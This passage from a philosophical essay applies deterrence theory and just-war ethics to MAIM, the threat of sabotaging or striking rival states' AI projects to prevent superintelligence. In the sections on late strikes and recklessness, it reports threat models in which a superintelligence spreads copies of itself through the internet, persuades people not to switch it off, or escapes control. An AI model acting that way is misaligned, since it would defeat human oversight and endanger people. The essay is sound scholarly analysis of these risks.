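Lewis's position is consistent, but it leaves open how a rational deterrer could form the intention to retaliate. To give yourself an intention, you would have to give yourself something that would move you to act on it, which sounds like a desire. If you then desired to retaliate, retaliating would seem rational. Lewis answers in a footnote that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy that one desire but conflict with your other desires.

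MacIntosh draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the deterrer ought to change its preferences so that retaliation would serve its new aims. In the example, it would have to come to value retaliation at more than 0.4. This keeps the usual view of rational action, but the state that retaliates no longer wants what it originally wanted. Such a change is close to what Kavka called self-corruption, and a government could not easily make it just by deciding to.

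### Gauthier's retraction

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence. He began with an example about promises. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping back. If he always does whatever will serve him best from then on, he won't help. The neighbour can foresee this, so each harvests alone.

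Gauthier's solution is to judge whole courses of action. The farmer who gives an assurance, receives help and returns it does better than if he had given no assurance. So it is rational for him to keep his word, even though he would gain more by breaking it once he has been helped. Roughly, Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent at least as well off as never having made it.

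Gauthier applies the same test to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on your intention, so by morning you have nothing to gain from drinking. Kavka concludes that drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thinks it would be, since you are better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither.

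A failed threat does not pass the test, because carrying it out leaves the person who made it worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier imagines two farmers who have always worked together to maintain the lane they share to the public road. The farmer further along the lane decides to stop helping because he expects the other to maintain it anyway. The other threatens to let it fall into ruin, though he would much rather maintain it alone than lose it. If his neighbour still stops helping, carrying out the threat leaves him without a usable lane, whereas if he had never made it, he would have lost only the help.

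When a farmer has to keep an assurance, he has already got what he wanted from it, but a farmer who has to carry out a threat has gained nothing by making it. Gauthier concludes that carrying out the threat would be irrational and that a rational farmer, knowing this, could not sincerely make it. The same is true of the deterrer in the numerical example, since retaliating would leave it with 0 when it could have had 0.4 by making no threat.

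Gauthier considers returning to his earlier view, on which the farmer would only have to check that the threat had been worth making, given what he knew at the time. Gauthier now rejects that view because the threat's failure has shown the farmer that he was wrong to believe it was his best course. He grants that the farmer's estimate may have been reasonable, and even that the farmer may have expected the threat to fail but thought it worth trying. But if the farmer carries out the threat, he persists in a course that he now knows has left him worse off, and the fact that the threat was reasonable to make is no reason to add to that loss.

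This reasoning also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so giving an assurance looks worthwhile. The neighbour can get 9 on his own, or 10 if he is certain to receive help in return. If the farmer promises to help only if the exchange will benefit him, the neighbour can expect only 8 from it and will refuse. So the farmer needs to give an unconditional assurance. But he knows that if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to him, keeping his word will leave him with 0 instead of 5, and by Gauthier's test he should then break it. He therefore cannot sincerely give the assurance.

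MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that a state whose main aim is to reduce harm in the world may be unable to deter an attack because it is so averse to harm. Gauthier accepts limits of this kind on what a rational agent can intend.

### General policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier thinks that some threats can still be rational if they belong to a general policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. A particular price war may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole has been profitable, the firm is still better off than it would have been without it, so retaliation passes his test.

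Suppose the deterrer in the numerical example faces ten separate disputes with the same values and probabilities. Without threats, it can expect a total of 7. If it makes threats and carries out those that fail, it can expect nine successes and one failure, for a total of 9. Even after carrying out the one failed threat, it would be 2 points ahead of where it would have been without threats.

Parfit's objection to an earlier version of Gauthier's view also applies here. Parfit imagines being on a desert island with someone who threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. He has made himself disposed to ignore threats, and because this once saved his life, the disposition has been good for him on the whole. Gauthier's view seems to imply that he should refuse and die. Parfit sees no reason to act on a disposition that is about to kill him merely because it was useful in the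 past.

The deterrer whose first nine threats worked is in much the same position, because it keeps those gains whatever it does in the tenth dispute. If carrying out the tenth threat would make later threats more credible, the deterrer has a good reason to carry it out, but this is an ordinary reason about future benefits and does not depend on Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the deterrer if it had to carry them out. If such a disaster is worth −100 on the scale used above, and the threat has only a one in a thousand chance of failing, its expected value is 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9. That is better than the 0.7 the deterrer could expect without a threat. But if the threat did fail, the deterrer would lose more by carrying it out than it had gained from three hundred successful threats, and would have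 done better with no policy. Gauthier concludes that no rational agent could knowingly and sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, however useful it might be.

This exception seems to cover a threat of all-out nuclear retaliation by a state that expects to suffer further destruction in return. Gauthier also suspects that threats might never be rational among fully rational agents, since such agents would naturally respond to a policy of threatening with a policy of resisting threats.

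For MAIM, the argument from policies works best on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A state might interfere covertly with several AI projects over many years and gain enough overall to make up for an occasional serious failure. With a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, a single failure might outweigh the gains from all the earlier successes. There may also be few earlier successes, if states race to superintelligence only once.

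### Whether a promise of sabotage is a threat or a warning

The arguments so far assume that the deterrer would rather not carry out its threat. Gauthier includes this in his definition of a threat. Someone who makes a threat expresses a conditional intention and supposes that the other party would rather give in than suffer the response. The response must also be inappropriate for the threatener on prudential, moral or legal grounds. Gauthier deals only with the prudential kind, so in his examples the response would always leave the threatener worse off. A farmer who says that he won't help a neighbour who won't help him is not making a threat in this sense.

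Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) Gauthier cites as a source for the analysis of commitment, distinguished threats from warnings. People who make a threat commit themselves to doing something they would prefer not to do when the time comes, while people who give a warning describe what they would have good reason to do anyway. Someone who gives a warning does not need to seem reckless or vengeful, because the other party only has to understand the speaker's interests. Lewis likewise excludes from paradoxical deterrence any case where retaliation would serve a real purpose.

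A promise of sabotage is therefore a warning if the deterrer would be better off sabotaging the project than letting it go ahead. On the earlier values, no offence (here, no bid for superintelligence) is worth 1 to the deterrer, and acquiescing in a bid is worth 0.4. Suppose successful sabotage is worth 0.7, because it stops the project but leaves a hostile rival that may try again, and war is worth 0. If *w* is the chance that sabotage leads to war, sabotage has an expected value of 0.7 × (1 − *w*), which is more than 0.4 as long as *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

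If the chance of war is 20%, sabotage is worth 0.56, and the deterrer has a good reason both to carry it out and to announce it in advance. A deterrer that sabotaged the project whenever a rival made a bid, but didn't announce this beforehand, could expect 0.78. If the announcement cuts the chance of a bid from 50% to 10%, its expected value rises to about 0.96.

If the chance of war is 60%, sabotage is worth only 0.28, and the deterrer would do better to acquiesce. Yet a sincere promise to sabotage would be worth about 0.93, compared with 0.7 for making no promise and acquiescing. The deterrer therefore faces the paradox about rationality again, because it has good reason to form an intention that it has good reason not to act on.

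The 43% limit depends on the invented values. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, as Delaney thinks China probably would, might value acquiescence at only 0.1. Sabotage would then be the better choice unless the chance of war exceeded about 86%. But if sabotage caused only a short delay and was worth 0.5, with acquiescence still at 0.4, the limit would fall to 20%.

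The calculation also leaves out sabotage that fails without starting a war. Suppose such a failure leaves the deterrer with the same 0.4 as acquiescing. Success is then 0.3 better than acquiescing and war is 0.4 worse, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is less than three-quarters of the chance of success. If the chance of success is 20%, the chance of war must be below 15%. MIRI's doubt that sabotage would do much more than delay a determined developer is therefore relevant to whether the deterrer is giving a warning or making a threat.

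A single announcement can contain both a warning and a threat. A state may have good reason to corrupt a training run but no good reason to bomb the data centre if that fails, because bombing is much more likely to start a war. If the state announces this plan, the sabotage is a warning and the bombing is a threat.

The developer state can also try to make sabotage against the deterrer's interests by declaring that it will treat any sabotage as an act of war. If the deterrer believes this, the chance of war may rise above the limit, and the deterrer's warning becomes a threat it would rather not carry out. But going to war over a ruined data centre might be far worse for the developer state than rebuilding, and if the deterrer can see that, the declaration should not worry it much. Each state then has an incentive to seem more reckless than it is, which brings back the problem with rationality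 that Schelling described.

These calculations concern only the deterrer's interests. A robber who would rather shoot a stubborn victim than leave a witness has a selfish reason to carry out his threat, so he does not face Gauthier's paradox, but the shooting would still be murder. Gauthier's definition allows for this, because a response can be morally inappropriate even when it serves the deterrer's interests. A state with a strong interest in sabotaging a data centre would still have to show that the sabotage was permissible.

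## Whether a justified strike removes the wrongful intention

A police officer who intends to shoot a gunman if he fires into a crowd intends nothing wrong, provided that shooting him would then be permissible. Defenders of MAIM can say the same of a state that intends to sabotage a dangerous AI project. Call this the dissolving argument, since if it works there is no paradox left to solve:

1. An intention violates the Wrongful Intentions Principle only if the intended act would be wrong in the circumstances in which the agent intends to do it.
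2. In some circumstances, sabotaging a dangerous AI project would be permissible.
3. A deterrer can intend to sabotage the project in those circumstances and in no others.
4. Such a deterrer therefore does not violate the principle.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to dispute. Even Kenny, who condemns the nuclear deterrent, relies on it when he says that one may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him. The claim that sabotage could be permissible is far more contentious.

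The third premise is about what a state can intend. On Kavka's later account, a group intends to do something if it has the means and plans to do it and would probably carry out those plans. A cabinet might sincerely resolve to strike only dangerous projects but command forces that would probably strike any project above a certain size. By Kavka's test, that state would not have its cabinet's limited intention.

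A deterrer may defend its threat by saying that it intends to strike only if striking would be right. This proviso helps only if there are circumstances, likely enough to worry its rival, in which the strike would be permissible. Kavka stipulates that retaliation by Nation N would be wrong. If N resolved to retaliate only when retaliating was right, it would in effect have resolved never to retaliate, and a rival that understood this would not be deterred.

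A deterrer also cannot rely on ignorance. The principle applies to acts that the agent knows to be wrong, and a state may well not know whether a particular act of sabotage would be wrong. Kavka avoids this difficulty by assuming, in a footnote, that his deterrer knows. Without that assumption, a careless state could satisfy the principle by not finding out whether its strike would be wrong. The dissolving argument is worth something only if the deterrer would require good evidence that a strike was permissible before striking.

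### The four conditions applied to a data centre

Kavka's necessity condition is met only if the deterrer probably has to intend a harmful sanction against innocent people. Whether a threat to a data centre meets it depends on the kind of sabotage. A plan to corrupt a training run doesn't meet it if the plan would hurt nobody. A plan to fire missiles at a building with technicians inside may meet it, at least if the technicians count as innocent and their foreseen deaths count as part of the sanction. The deterrer may not be able to keep to the milder plan. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks.

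The threat seems unlikely to be effective in Kavka's sense, which requires that the intention would very likely prevent the offence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. Such a state might as well carry on and hope its project survives. MIRI adds that developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them.

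Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a determined rival. The rival would have to divert resources from research to protecting its project, and would confirm its belligerence by ignoring every warning. These are real benefits, but they don't make the threat very likely to prevent the offence. Nation N would have no justification for an ineffective threat, but a state planning sabotage has a further justification, because the sabotage might stop the project even if the announcement deterred nobody. MIRI's evidence counts against that justification too, since a short delay from sabotage is a poor reason to hurt anyone or risk a war.

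A harmless cyberattack also fails the scale condition, since Kavka requires both the offence and the sanction to do very great harm. Failing this condition does not count against the deterrer. But the risk of escalation could change the result. If sabotage carried even a 1% chance of a war that would kill 50 million people, it would add 500,000 expected deaths, even if nobody at the data centre was hurt.

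The wrongness condition is that the deterrer would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. Kavka notes that retaliation might be wrong even after a real offence, for example because the offender is insane, the retaliation is disproportionate, or it would seriously harm other people. These reasons can also apply when the target is a building. The developer state's leaders might not understand the danger they were creating, and a strike might kill too many people or people who weren't responsible. But a strike in time could still prevent the harm, while N's retaliation could not, so the reasons against the strike need not be conclusive.

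Only this last condition decides whether the deterrer's intention is wrongful. A threat to murder one researcher fails the scale condition, but the deterrer still intends murder. A missile strike that would kill several innocent people might meet all the other conditions, but if saving millions would make it permissible, the deterrer intends nothing wrong.

### A good leader and a justified strike

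Kavka's other two paradoxes also depend on the wrongness condition. In his nuclear case, a good leader cannot intend to retaliate because the leader sees conclusive reasons against it. If sabotage would be permissible and would prevent a disaster, the reasons for intending it are also reasons for doing it. A leader can then form the intention without learning to want revenge or handing control to someone who already wants it.

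Kavka imagines three people who face his nuclear problem. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds in corrupting himself, and a third sincerely tries but is too virtuous to manage it. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the third most, although he is the only one who fails at what he sets out to do. A leader who plans a justified strike does not face this problem, because intending such a strike does not require corrupting oneself. A government also lacks Kavka's reason to avoid reforming officers who would sabotage any rival project, dangerous or not, since the reformed officers could still carry out the justified strikes.

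The third paradox could still be true in other cases. Kavka credits Donald Regan with the example of a villain who will kill a great many hostages unless a good man corrupts himself, and perhaps the man should. The example has nothing to do with whether deterrence requires a wrongful intention, so a defender of MAIM can leave that case unresolved.

The paradox about rationality could also remain, since a morally permissible strike would still be foolish if it would probably start a war that the deterrer would lose.

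### Lewis on striking only when it would be right

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis describes two ways a deterrent threat can escape the paradox. Forming the intention may be wrong for an independent reason, such as the threat being too risky, unlikely to work, or damaging to relations between the two sides. Or carrying out the threat may be right because it would serve a real purpose, or would at least seem to have some chance of serving one. Someone who condemns MAIM as recklessly dangerous can therefore still agree with its defenders that there is no paradox.

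Lewis thinks that real nuclear deterrence isn't paradoxical either. He compares the paradox to a puzzle for Christians, in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. If you accepted, you would apparently be both a splendid hero and a damned soul. Lewis thinks a Christian should reply that the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation, so the case is "completely bogus". He thinks it is equally bogus to imagine a commander who knows, after a nuclear attack, that only vengeance is left.

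The commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but much less about how many of his people would survive or whether the enemy would do further damage. Surrender might be best, but so might destroying the enemy's unfired weapons, or a limited reply that persuaded the enemy to stop. A counterattack might also provoke further attacks, and it would kill vast numbers of people whom Lewis regards as the enemy government's victims. Lewis concludes that launching it might well be right. If the commander and his officers intend to launch only the right sort of counterattack, and to do so "if and only if it would be right", their intention isn't wrongful.

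Lewis uses "right" to mean subjectively right, the best gamble given what the agent believes. He illustrates the difference between subjective and objective rightness with an epidemic in which you have locked all the antitoxin in a safe and forgotten the combination. The subjectively right thing to do may be to look for a safecracker, even if this takes a week. The objectively right thing is to dial the correct combination at once, but you don't know it. Similarly, a state might be subjectively right to sabotage a project that would have failed on its own.

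Lewis adds that an act may be the best gamble given someone's beliefs and still be wrong in a broader sense, if those beliefs are irrational given the evidence. A government that convinced itself, against the evidence, that every rival data centre was about to produce a superintelligence could not justify its strikes by citing that belief.

Sabotaging an AI project before it can become dangerous has a clearer purpose than Lewis's counterattack. His commander would have to kill vast numbers of people without knowing whether he had a country left to protect. The deterrer's country is intact, and sabotage might kill nobody. But the commander knows that the enemy has attacked, while the deterrer has to judge, perhaps from espionage alone, whether the project would have become dangerous and what its owners would have done with it. Lewis calls the counterattack as right "as any choice could be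 in so desperate and tragic a predicament", but the deterrer may have months to negotiate and gather evidence, which would leave it less excuse for acting on a guess.

His defence also depends on a factual claim, that the threat of a rightful counterattack is frightening enough to deter. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, because even an attack confined to the enemy's missiles would do terrible damage, although such an attack is hard to justify. The claim is less plausible for sabotage. MIRI thinks merely delaying a project would not deter a highly motivated rival, and that an adequate threat would probably have to include wider punishment. The sabotage that is easiest to justify may therefore not be frightening enough to deter.

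A state that wanted to follow Lewis's rule would also need a way to tell when a strike was right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, comes close to his rule in its notes on the use of force, which treat military action as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, aimed only at preventing superintelligence and ending once the threat is gone. But the treaty also needs rules that inspectors can apply, so it prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The paper describes its numerical limits as guesses. A state that enforced the treaty's rules exactly might therefore attack a harmless project, although the draft also calls for reviews to prevent abuse.

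### Coercion without a wrongful intention

Someone who has photographs of a politician taking a bribe is free to publish them. If he threatens to publish them unless she pays him, he is a blackmailer, even though publishing them would not be wrong. A threat can therefore be wrong even when the threatened act and the intention to do it are both innocent. The dissolving argument removes only the objection that the deterrer intends something wrong. It doesn't show that the deterrer may use that intention to control what another state does.

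Much depends on what the deterrer demands. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the real coercion is the rival's pursuit of total dominance, a deterrer that demands only an end to that pursuit is more like someone warning off an attacker than a blackmailer. A deterrer that used the same threat to win trade concessions would not have this defence.

Demands for inspection are harder to judge. MIRI points out that MAIM's proponents want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but that without inspections the deterrer may not know which projects to sabotage. The deterrer might therefore have to threaten projects that were not destabilising, or assets unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this "blackmail" and says that states have reason to resist it. The dissolving argument would not apply to such threats, because the danger of one project does not make it permissible to destroy something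 else.

The argument covers only the strike that the deterrer intends, so a state that intends to bomb the building if a cyberattack fails needs to justify both the cyberattack and the bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival kept hardening its project and refused to negotiate, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these steps would be, so nobody can tell whether taking them would be right.

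### Striking too late

Delay can remove the justification for a strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They conclude that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it became superintelligent. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme.

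Suppose a missile strike has a 60% chance of stopping an unfinished project. If the deterrer waits until there is a 90% chance that copies exist elsewhere, the strike's chance of working falls to 6% (60% of the remaining 10%), while the people in the building are in as much danger as before. If the system has certainly spread, destroying the building would be mere retaliation. Like nation N, the deterrer would have made a threat that failed and would protect nothing by carrying it out. If the deterrer knew in advance that such a strike would be wrong, then under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, it would also be wrong to intend one.

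Lewis's point about uncertainty might justify some late strikes. The deterrer might not know whether any copies existed, or might have reason to believe that the finished system still needed the chips in that building. A strike could then be the best gamble available. This defence weakens as evidence of copying accumulates, and a government could not preserve it by ignoring that evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough time to act, because most projections put the interval between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence at months to years. MIRI notes that others find a much faster process plausible, and thinks waiting for a recursion to begin would leave little margin for error. It would rather set the limit earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. An earlier limit would leave more time to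 act, but the deterrer would have less evidence that the project would ever become dangerous. It might have to choose between a strike that was hard to justify and one that was unlikely to work.

The time limit also gives the developer state an incentive to hide its project and finish quickly, since sabotage will no longer be justified once the system has spread. A deterrer could try to remove this incentive by threatening to destroy the developer state's industry or cities even after the project had succeeded. That would be a threat of retaliation much like nation N's, and it would bring back the original paradox if it could deter only when the deterrer sincerely intended to carry it out. MAIM can do without retaliation only if the prospect of disruption beforehand is enough to deter.

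### The International Court of Justice on threats of force

International law has a rule that resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996) whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. In its advisory opinion, the court reasoned that when a state announces it is ready to use force if certain events occur, the threat is illegal if using that force would be illegal for any reason. The court observed that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued otherwise.

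The legal rule concerns what a state declares, whereas the moral principle concerns what it intends. A state that threatened to bomb a city but was bluffing would break the legal rule without having the wrongful intention, while a state that secretly planned to bomb the city would have the wrongful intention without breaking the rule against threats. The court treated the lawfulness of the force as a requirement for a lawful threat, but it did not say that every threat to use lawful force was lawful. Similarly, the Wrongful Intentions Principle does not imply that every threat to do something permissible is permissible.

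The opinion is also relevant to strikes that come too late to stop an AI system from spreading. The court noted that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, and that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A state that destroyed a data centre after the system had spread would struggle to show that the attack was necessary for its defence. By the court's reasoning, if the attack would be unlawful, an earlier threat to carry it out would be too.

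Sabotage before the system is finished is a harder case. The court's examples of illegal threats include threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A developer state could argue that its AI programme is such a path, so any threat to bomb its data centres is illegal. Hendrycks and Khoja would call the sabotage self-defence. The court's rule cannot settle the dispute, because it makes the legality of the threat depend on the legality of the strike, which the two sides disagree about.

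## Whether an AI project that has attacked no one can justify preventive force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that bombed a rival's data centre could claim self-defence, but its rival would only have been training a computer system.

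Lawyers disagree about how literally to read Article 51. Some think a state must wait until it is attacked, while others think the word "inherent" preserves an older customary right to strike first when an attack is about to begin. The classic statement of that right comes from Daniel Webster, an American secretary of state. In 1837 British forces had crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Webster replied that such an act required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. According to *Preemption* (2010), a review of an essay collection on the subject, the right has stayed this narrow because people feared that states would interpret a wider one too permissively.

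Neither reading covers a danger that a state expects in a year or two. Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, treats preventive war as uncontroversially illegal and says that lawyers argue only about imminent attacks. In 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would "adapt" the concept of imminence to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. McMahan agrees with the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan that this abandoned the imminence requirement while appearing to revise it. Hendrycks and Khoja stretch the word similarly when they expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat". The threat may be grave, but its timing depends on unfinished research, and then on what the rival's leaders decide to do with the result.

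A missile strike plainly counts as force. The law is less clear about a cyberattack that ruins a training run, because lawyers dispute how much damage a cyber operation must do before it counts.

### What "imminent" could mean

Preventive force might still be morally right where it is illegal. McMahan points out that all defence is preventive in a sense, since nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. On this view, an attack in progress matters because it is very good evidence that harm will follow, and other evidence can be as good. In his Paralysis Case, you are about to become temporarily paralysed, and an old enemy plans to kill you then. You have overheard him discussing the plan and read it in his diary, but he has convinced the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if nothing else will save you.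 Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, also makes the justification depend on evidence rather than timing, and accepts that a few preventive wars might be moral.

David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher, thinks preventive war is almost never justified, but timing is not his main objection. In a 2026 podcast interview with William Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he imagined a machine that kills its victim a year after someone pulls a lever. The victim need not wait out the year before acting in self-defence, because the attacker has already begun the attack.

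A government that calls a rival's AI project an imminent threat might mean that the rival is about to use the system against it, that the system is about to become superintelligent, or that the last chance to stop it is about to pass. Webster meant only an impending attack. The last chance to stop an AI system could come much earlier than an attack, since sabotage is useless once copies of the system have spread.

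The pace of AI research makes it hard to say when that last chance would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. By late 2026, they report, many people expected general human-level AI within a decade and a few thought it had arrived. They also think AI has arguably begun to improve itself, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. A nervous government could cite this evidence for years to call every leading project an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's test, an intelligence recursion, is stricter, because a project whose staff still direct the agents would not meet it. But the staff might gradually stop directing them, and a foreign intelligence service might not notice.

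Just cause must require more than a large expected harm. If expected harm were the only test, and the threat did not have to be imminent, a very weak suspicion could seem to justify an attack when the stakes are this large. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that killed a billion people would count as a thousand deaths.

### Walzer's test and Luban's warning

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer (1977) allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat". This requires that another state has shown a manifest intent to injure, that its active preparations make this intent a positive danger, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. It isn't enough that the other state is a potential enemy or has ill will.

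An AI project most easily meets the part of Walzer's test about waiting, at least if nobody could resist the finished system. Preparation is harder to judge, because the same data centre might train a system to design weapons or drugs. Evidence of intent is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both express a determination to win a race, not a plan to injure the loser. Orders to use the new system to disarm China would be stronger evidence, if spies found them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that pursuing total dominance is threatening enough, but to satisfy Walzer they would have to show that the developer state meant to use its dominance to do harm.

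If the danger is loss of control, nobody intends any injury, so the project does not meet Walzer's test for justifying force against it. But the test may be the wrong one for such a case, since Walzer designed it to identify enemies.

In his 2004 article *Preventive War*, whose central sections also appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), David Luban concludes that a rule allowing every state to wage preventive war would justify too many wars. He would make an exception for wars against rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm. He also rules out preventive war in response to threats to a state's interest in a rising standard of living, or threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts.

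These limits exclude much of what might alarm a government about AI. A state that feared only that a rival's economy would outgrow its own would have no just cause. Starting an intelligence recursion to dominate other states, or despite a serious risk of losing control, would be a deliberate act. But Luban's exception applies only to rogue states, and the United States and China would each deny being one and perhaps suspect the other of being one. If each could decide for itself which states were rogue, the exception would come close to the general licence that Luban rejects.

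McMahan gives the example of the Bush administration, which defended its invasion of Iraq by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its hostile rhetoric. Critics replied that the United States had all three. Rodin doubts arguments that appeal to the effects of a general rule, because there is little good evidence about what those effects would be in the long term. He prefers to ask what the people under attack have done to lose their right not to be harmed.

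### Liability before an attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines what might lead states to attack one another's AI projects. The newsletter Import AI lists its main variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms. Their variables may help to predict an attack, but none of them concerns whether the rival has done anything wrong. McMahan similarly objects that defences of preventive war dwell on the fears of the state that wants to strike and omit what its target has done.

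McMahan illustrates the problem with a five-year-old who has a rare combination of genes. More than 99% of the people who have it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. Many people would reluctantly agree to lock the child up for life. But the child has committed no crime, so McMahan thinks locking him up would wrong him even if it were permissible, and that society would owe him compensation and as normal a life as possible. His confinement would be a quarantine rather than a punishment. Preventive war seems to treat people in a similar way, but it kills them instead of confining them.

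Traditional just war theory leads to a stricter conclusion. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, repeats Thomas Nagel's observation that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless". By this criterion, a preventive war has no legitimate targets, because soldiers training in peacetime are currently harmless, and so are engineers training a model. McMahan rejects the criterion. He thinks people become liable to attack through moral responsibility for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that can justify war, and he describes three ways someone might acquire this responsibility before attacking anyone.

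One way to become liable to preventive force is to commit a lesser wrong that makes a later attack more likely. A violent husband holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves for military service, and she has good reason to think he will kill her. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but captivity together with the danger to her life might. Tax fraud would not make him liable, because it has nothing to do with that danger. McMahan suggests that Egypt may have made itself liable in the same way when it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in 1967. The closure alone was too small a wrong to justify a war, but it was connected with the threat of an attack.

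A person can become liable to preventive force by planning and preparing an attack, as the enemy in the Paralysis Case does. The most controversial basis for liability is simply intending to attack. McMahan imagines that the enemy has made no plans but has firmly decided to kill you once you are paralysed, and that you know this for certain. He thinks even this can make the enemy liable, because the decision greatly increases your risk of being killed. But such knowledge would be common only if we had an infallible "intentionometer", and a state's intentions are harder to know than an individual's because its decisions depend on many people with conflicting aims.

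Leaders who were planning to use a superintelligence to conquer other states would be liable on this account. It is less clear whether their workers would be. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, imagines a country whose leaders are secretly planning an unjust war for the following year, while its soldiers train at their bases, unaware of the plan. He tentatively holds that these soldiers share liability, because they chose to join an organisation that would order them to fight and had the bad luck to serve leaders who were about to give an unjust order. Conscripts are less liable, and soldiers who would refuse the order or retire before it came aren't liable at all, but an attacker couldn't tell these groups apart.

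An engineer at an AI company has made no promise to fight. She may believe that the system will cure diseases. Unless she knows of a plan for conquest, she seems to bear even less responsibility for it than McMahan's soldiers bear for their leaders' war. Loss of control is different because the engineers create that danger themselves. Those who understand the risk are more like the planners of an attack than like soldiers who know nothing about it. Guards and cleaners have little responsibility in either case.

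A strike aimed only at computers avoids part of this problem. McMahan notes that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was meant to destroy only a facility, and he does not regard it as a preventive war. Less is needed to make a state liable to lose a building than to make a person liable to be killed, and less still to make the state liable to lose a few weeks of computation. Any deaths in the building would need a separate justification.

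### Recklessness without hostile intent

Suppose a man keeps unstable explosives in the cellar of a block of flats. He wishes his neighbours no harm and sincerely believes the explosives are safe. If he ignores their protests and the police won't come, his neighbours may surely break in and make the explosives harmless. His sincerity may excuse him from blame, but it does not give him a right to keep endangering other people.

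McMahan's reasoning seems to support this judgement, although he applies it to people who plan or intend an attack. He thinks an enemy who has only formed an intention is liable because he is responsible for a greatly increased risk of an unjust death. A reckless developer is also responsible for such a risk. Rodin requires a wrongful act that has already begun, but his example of a delayed machine suggests that he might accept the argument too. Someone who pulls the lever on a machine that may kill everyone next year has already created the danger, and no further decision of his is needed for it to cause harm. An AI project that is likely to escape control resembles that machine.

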